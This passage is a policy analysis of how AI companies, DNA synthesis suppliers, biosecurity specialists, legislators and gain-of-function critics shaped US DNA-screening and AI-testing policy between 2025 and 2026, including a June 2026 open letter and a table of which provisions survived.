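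The best dated record of what groups requested is the comments they submitted on the AI Action Plan, which OSTP invited in early 2025. Just Security's list of respondents includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable and the News/Media Alliance. Comments were due by 15 March, seven weeks before Executive Order 14292 and four months before the plan was released.

### Frontier AI companies

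On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve AISI, build on its testing agreements with companies, and have NIST develop national security tests with defence and intelligence agencies. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It had also found that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner clearly meant harm.

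In a comment a week later, OpenAI (2025) proposed a voluntary partnership that would give companies a single "front door" to the government. The Commerce Department would run it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". The partnership would set technical standards, share classified intelligence on threats and check foreign models for back doors. Companies that took part would get relief from state AI laws.

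CAISI's mandate of June 2025 gave both companies much of what they wanted. OpenAI's request is the more interesting one, because 82 days earlier it had asked for a duty to look for back doors in foreign models, and AISI had no comparable duty. The match doesn't prove that OpenAI influenced the mandate. Both companies wrote at length about DeepSeek, but officials could have drawn the same lesson from its release on their own.

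Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's comment. But Anthropic has an interest in appearing influential, and several other commenters had also asked for a federal testing body.

AI companies had good but uneven access to officials. Technology leaders persuaded the White House to postpone its order on frontier models in May 2026, and six companies signed the White House accord that September. But the White House also removed a former Anthropic researcher as head of CAISI after four days, and Commerce put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's standing with the administration therefore probably contributed little to the survival of federal testing.

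Anthropic also did not get several things it requested. It had recommended using the October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security to develop testing, but Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. It wanted tighter controls on chip exports, but Stewart reports in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the administration licensed sales of advanced chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. OpenAI has not obtained the relief it wanted from state laws, and getting it would take an act of Congress.

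DNA screening was not a priority for Anthropic or OpenAI in March 2025. Anthropic's comment did not mention it, and none of OpenAI's five headline proposals dealt with it. The companies may have raised it privately, but their public campaign for it came after Executive Order 14292 and the AI Action Plan had endorsed it.

### DNA synthesis companies

The larger DNA suppliers have wanted clear federal rules for about twenty years. Epstein and colleagues write that seven firms formed an early consortium in the summer of 2006, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. A 2004 law had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and it defined the virus so broadly that the definition arguably covered the harmless virus used in the vaccine. Companies therefore feared that filling an ordinary order could be a serious crime.

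Suppliers have generally wanted rules, but they have also cared about how much the rules would cost. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a cheaper screening method, an automatic check against a preselected, regularly updated list with no human review. Critics thought it less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew it within months.

Weathers reports that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the current industry group, has endorsed legislation to extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. He explains that as DNA gets cheaper, screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs, so suppliers are more tempted to drop it. A legal requirement would protect the consortium's members, which screen, from rivals that do not.

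The federal rules required little new from those firms. Twist Bioscience attested on 16 October 2024 that it met the 2024 Framework, six months before the purchasing condition began. The suppliers gained a growing market for screened DNA and, in the 2026 Policy, a common federal standard. They also avoided the heaviest penalties, which fall on buyers. But they did not get their main request, a rule covering every supplier.

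The companies that speak for the industry are also a minority of it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen. Many of the others are probably small, and some may screen without advertising it. These other suppliers would pay most of the new cost of a universal rule, and they have had little part in the public debate.

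### Biosecurity specialists and their funders

More of the eventual policy matched the specialists' requests than any other group's. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made four main recommendations: preserve the 2024 Framework, have AISI develop biosecurity tests for AI models, invest in data and computing power, and train more people in both AI and biology.

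They repeatedly wrote "AISI or its equivalent", which suggests that they expected the institute to change its name or move, and cared more about keeping its work. They also tailored their comment to its audience by presenting testing as a way to protect America's lead in AI and a source of business for American testing firms.

NTI made similar requests on 14 March (NTI 2025). In *Public Comment*, Carter and Teran urged the administration to strengthen the Framework, raise AISI's status, fund research on safeguards for biological models, and promote screening abroad. They wanted OSTP to update the Framework every two years, but Executive Order 14292 requires a review at least every four years.

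The administration kept the testing body and eventually strengthened the screening rules. The specialists were much less successful on biological design models. Hopkins and colleagues had asked for guidance that would apply the government's dual-use research policy to work done on computers. Seven weeks later, Trump ordered that policy replaced, and the new version does not apply to most purely computational work. The safeguards research that NTI wanted has no clear place in federal policy either.

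Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made its requests closer to the AI Action Plan's release. On 9 July 2025, two weeks before the plan came out, Weathers asked OSTP to replace attestation with outside checks, extend the purchasing rule beyond life-science funding, and support a system for spotting orders split between suppliers. The plan contains a version of each, but it was due on 22 July and was probably close to finished when he wrote. The 2026 Policy later limited the purchasing rule to life-science funding again, and there is no sign that suppliers have a system for sharing customer data.

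The idea of comparing orders across suppliers was also much older than ARI's proposal. Epstein and colleagues trace it to 2004, when the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would check suspicious orders and look for related ones at other companies, so an official could have taken the idea from any of two decades of reports.

Specialists had good working contacts with officials. Parker, who probably drafted the screening clause in the May 2025 order, had spoken at an NTI event, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security belonged to AISI's consortium of outside experts. These contacts did not produce quick results. In October 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked OSTP to release the overdue screening framework, but OSTP took another year to do so.

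### National security legislators and the biotechnology commission

Members of both parties in Congress have treated DNA screening as a defence issue, and the intelligence agencies have given them grounds to do so. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, an analysis by Ishan Mehta and Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins, notes that every annual threat assessment since 2022 has described biological weapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The discovery of an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas added to the concern. Senator Tom Cotton, a sponsor of the main screening bill, cited it as a warning about China.

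Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the White House about AI and biosecurity in October 2022, and Representative Julia Brownley led a letter on gene synthesis screening on 10 April 2024. OSTP released the 2024 Framework 19 days later, but Executive Order 14110 had already required OSTP to release it by the end of April. Brownley's letter may have encouraged OSTP, but it was not the reason the Framework existed.

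It is also hard to tell whether the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, influenced Executive Order 14292. The commission published a paper on gene synthesis security in April 2024 and included screening in its final report on 8 April 2025, 27 days before the order. But the White House was familiar with the idea before that report. Parker had recommended federal screening rules to the Senate the year before, and OSTP already had a framework in place.

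Legislators have real power over agencies through budgets and hearings, but they have achieved little in AI biosecurity. The House passed a bill on NIST standards in July 2026, and no screening mandate has become law. Senator Ossoff asked OSTP where the framework was and does not seem to have received a public answer. Congress has also been enacting fewer bills than ever, which Mehta and Hopkins cite as a general obstacle.

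### Critics of gain-of-function research

These critics had the best access. Robert Redfield, who called for a pause on risky research in February 2025, had run the CDC in Trump's first term. Parker, who shared many of their concerns, worked in the White House. Executive Order 14292 suspended funding about three months after Redfield's request, and reporting at the time described Parker as steering the order. The evidence of their influence is therefore stronger than similar wording alone would be, although part of it comes from one anonymous source.

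The critics did not get everything they wanted. The signed order left out the criminal penalties that officials had discussed, the replacement policy came eleven months late, and OSTP does not seem to have published the promised strategy for privately funded laboratories.

The critics' effect on DNA screening was indirect but may have been large. Most of the screening clause came from Biden's AI order, but their campaign led to the presidential order that included it, with penalties that the 2024 Framework lacked. A separate order on DNA screening might have taken much longer to reach the president. Without an order, the Framework could have stayed in place with nobody checking suppliers, or disappeared.

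### Academic protein designers

In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design*. The signatories' commitments included buying DNA only from suppliers that screen for biosecurity risks. OSTP announced a similar federal rule the following month, but Executive Order 14110 had called for that rule before the statement was published, so the scientists were supporting a policy that was already planned.

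They were less visible publicly in 2025. The closest they came to a submission on the AI Action Plan was the one from EBRC (2025), the engineering biology consortium, whose members include companies and researchers from across the field. EBRC also had a direct role in policy through its work with NIST on screening standards.

The result was very favourable to the designers. The reporting threshold for biological models was dropped, no federal rule replaced it, and the AI Action Plan promised them more data. This should not be credited to their influence, because the threshold was part of a reporting system that mainly concerned the large AI companies, and the whole system ended at once.

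### The open letter of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 members of nearly all these groups made the same request to Congress in a letter signed by more than 120 people. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter, according to Mint.

| Group | Examples of signatories |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), Alexandr Wang (Meta) |
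| DNA suppliers | Leaders of Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies, ATUM and Ribbon Bio |
| Biosecurity specialists and funders | Tom Inglesby (Johns Hopkins), Kevin Esvelt (MIT), Christine Wormuth (NTI), two co-founders of Sentinel Bio |
| Former security officials | Gerald Parker, Richard Danzig, Andy Weber |
| Critics of gain-of-function research | Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels, co-founders of the campaign group Biosafety Now |
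| Protein and genome researchers | David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design, and David Haussler |

The signatories wanted Congress to make screening mandatory for both DNA orders and synthesis machines. Suppliers would check sequences and customers, and keep records of orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. The signatories called on Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidance.

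The letter calls the evidence on present-day AI risk "genuinely mixed" and argues that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI. This probably made it easier for Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his scepticism about AI hype, to sign alongside the heads of the AI companies. An introduction by the organisers in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* describes screening as "pro-AI and pro-safety".

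The proposal in the letter would require nothing of AI companies. Their leaders endorsed a duty that DNA suppliers would carry out, with suppliers and their customers paying for it. The suppliers that signed had mostly paid for screening already. This partly explains why Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation could call the proposal "noncontroversial". Few, if any, of those most likely to object, such as small suppliers that do not screen, are among the signatories.

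Two signatories, Parker and Dean Ball, are especially relevant to the question of influence. Ball, who signed as a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, was reportedly the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan. Both men publicly supported screening after leaving government. Parker had already taken this position before he joined the administration. Ball's signature is weaker evidence because it does not show what he argued for while the plan was being written.

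By December 2026 Congress had not passed the law the signatories wanted. California had enacted a version of it, based on the 2024 Framework, and the 2026 Policy included a record-keeping rule for suppliers to federally funded buyers. Both measures came a few months after the letter but had begun before it. California's bill dated from February, and the federal policy from an order signed the year before.

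### Mehta and Hopkins on the momentum behind screening

Mehta and Hopkins offer the fullest explanation of why screening survived. They use the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Here, reconstructed viruses, the pandemic and fears about AI made the problem visible. Industry protocols and federal guidance provided the solution. Security concerns, bipartisan interest and an industry willing to accept rules made the politics favourable.

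The theory fits the history well and explains why no single group needed to be decisive. It is less helpful for predicting what happens next, because almost any successful policy looks in hindsight as if a problem, a solution and politics came together.

Mehta and Hopkins measure momentum mainly by counting federal actions. They find 3 between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. But by the dates in their list, 14 of the 18 came before Trump returned to office. The pace then fell from about one every two months to about one every three and a half months. They also give a letter from a member of Congress the same weight as an executive order, and they leave out the AI Action Plan. Their count is better evidence of interest under Biden than of momentum that lasted through the change of administration.

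Hopkins also took part in the policy debate as lead author of her centre's comment on the AI Action Plan. She and Mehta want screening to become mandatory. They call the revocation of Executive Order 14110 a setback and warn that regulation could entrench large suppliers. To address this, they propose public NIST standards and a bigger market for independent screening companies that small suppliers could hire.

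*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) calls the fear of regulatory capture "largely unpersuasive". It argues that the market has many competing suppliers, that cheap screening tools exist, and that regulators can adapt the rules to different kinds of business. These are good reasons to think capture is avoidable. But an expensive rule could drive out many of the small firms in this market, and free software does not do the customer checks. Two of the three authors work for ARI, which campaigns for a mandate.

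Franz and colleagues also argue that a mandate would add little for companies that serve federally funded researchers, because the May 2025 order already required those companies to screen. That was an overstatement in February 2026, because the order put the duty on buyers and the framework that was supposed to define proper screening did not yet exist.

Like suppliers, companies that sell screening software stand to gain. Kevin Flyangolts, who signed the open letter, runs one of them, Aclid. His expertise is useful, and he helped with the comparison of screening tools that used a NIST test set. But a legal duty to screen would bring his company customers, and Mehta and Hopkins propose tax incentives for firms like it.

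### Whether one network of funders set the agenda

Another suspicion, which has some basis, is that a small group of philanthropic funders created the appearance of a broad consensus. Sentinel Bio funds work on screening and has campaigned for it, and two of its co-founders signed the letter. Mehta and Hopkins cite an article by Sentinel Bio's staff to support their claim that synthesis remains the key point at which to stop misuse.

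Journalism on the subject has similar ties. Stewart's article appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Stewart discloses this, his past work there and his new job at another funder, Longview Philanthropy. Since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, much of what the public knows about it has also come from Transformer. These ties don't make the reporting wrong, but funding, research and coverage from overlapping circles provide less independent confirmation than they seem to.

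The strongest reply is that the main ideas are older than the current campaign. In 2004, Church proposed screening every order. The federal biosecurity advisory board recommended the funding condition in 2006, and a 2007 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, MIT and CSIS listed options including approved screening software and checks on users. In August 2020, during Trump's first term, HHS asked for public comments on revising its screening guidance.

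It would also be hard to explain the support by one source of money, because it includes the critics of gain-of-function research, the conservative group American Compass and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Specialists failed to get safeguards for biological models, which suggests that a well-organised campaign was not enough by itself.

Funders probably affected how much attention screening received and how well its supporters made their case, but there is no public evidence that they shaped the text of Executive Order 14292 or the 2026 Policy.

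### Who backed each provision and who pays

| Provision | Who backed it in public | Who bears the cost | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying DNA from suppliers that screen | Specialists, large suppliers and legislators, joined in 2026 by AI company leaders | Suppliers, universities and laboratories | Kept and made stricter |
| Outside tests of suppliers | ARI and EBRC | NIST and suppliers | Lapsed in January 2025, returned in the 2026 Policy |
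| Screening for privately funded buyers | All six groups, at least through individual signatories | Private laboratories and suppliers that do not screen | No federal law, but a California law |
| Sharing data on suspicious customers | ARI and Johns Hopkins specialists | Suppliers and whoever runs the system | Recommended in 2025, with no sign of a system |
| Voluntary tests of AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI and specialists | The government and companies that take part | Kept, but CAISI no longer publishes its assessments |
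| Compulsory reports from AI developers | The Biden administration | AI developers | Ended in January 2025 |
| Memorandum on AI and national security | Anthropic | Federal agencies | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Security reviews of federal data | No prominent campaign | Federal agencies | Ended in January 2025 |
| Limits on gain-of-function research | Critics of the research and some senators | Universities and researchers | Introduced in May 2025 and still in place |

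### How well each explanation fits

Public defence partly explains which policies lasted. The purchasing rule and the testing of AI models both had several defenders, and both lasted. Compulsory reporting by AI developers had hardly any defenders, and Anthropic, OpenAI, NTI and the Johns Hopkins specialists did not include its return among their main requests in March 2025. Anthropic thought that developers should have to test their models if the evidence showed critical risks, but it wanted the government to build its own expertise first. The October 2024 memorandum is a counterexample, because Trump rescinded it even though Anthropic had publicly defended it.

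The burden a provision placed on AI companies explains slightly better whether it lasted. Voluntary testing survived, while the compulsory reporting duty ended. No inherited biosecurity rule that imposed a binding duty on AI developers is still in force. But this rests on essentially one case, the reporting duty, which Trump revoked as part of a whole order that his party disliked for other reasons. A low burden was also not enough to save a provision, since the security reviews of federal data placed no burden on companies and still ended.

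The administration was willing to impose burdens on some groups. Its gain-of-function policy and the penalties for buying unscreened DNA both fall heavily on universities, which are large and well connected. The pattern is therefore better evidence of which groups this administration wanted to protect than of how power works in general.

The influence of officials seems to best explain which details of the policy lasted. Much of the wording of Biden's screening clause reappeared in Trump's order, and the likely drafter had supported the same measures before he took office. NIST kept working on standards and began monthly tests of screening tools in August 2025, though the framework this work would support was already overdue. As of January 2025, Homeland Security had not started the tests it was supposed to run, so there was no existing programme to protect, and the plan for them returned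 only when another agency took on the job.

The best explanation for why screening stayed on the agenda is that several groups supported it, each for its own reason. AI companies could point to a safeguard outside their own products, and large suppliers wanted fair competition. Specialists wanted a barrier that worked whichever AI model was used, and critics of risky research wanted tighter control over laboratories. The customer database had a narrower group of supporters and made much less progress.

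The fifteen-month delay suggests that this coalition did not have real power over the government. Its members wanted the new framework throughout, and specialists and a senator asked for it in writing, but OSTP did not issue it any sooner. Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts had stalled biosecurity work at HHS. OSTP, which was responsible for the framework, may have had similar problems. The open letter shows that Parker had left the White House by June 2026, but not whether he left before the deadline.

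The policy came five months after the letter, so pressure from the AI companies may have helped at the end, but the only evidence for this is the order of events. OSTP had published its overdue policy on dangerous research in July and may simply have been working through a backlog.

A broad group waited more than a year for a measure that almost nobody publicly opposed, but the White House responded much faster when technology leaders objected to its order on frontier models. It postponed the signing, and the version Trump signed soon afterwards gave the government much less time with each new model. A few well-placed people could apparently slow or soften a measure within days.
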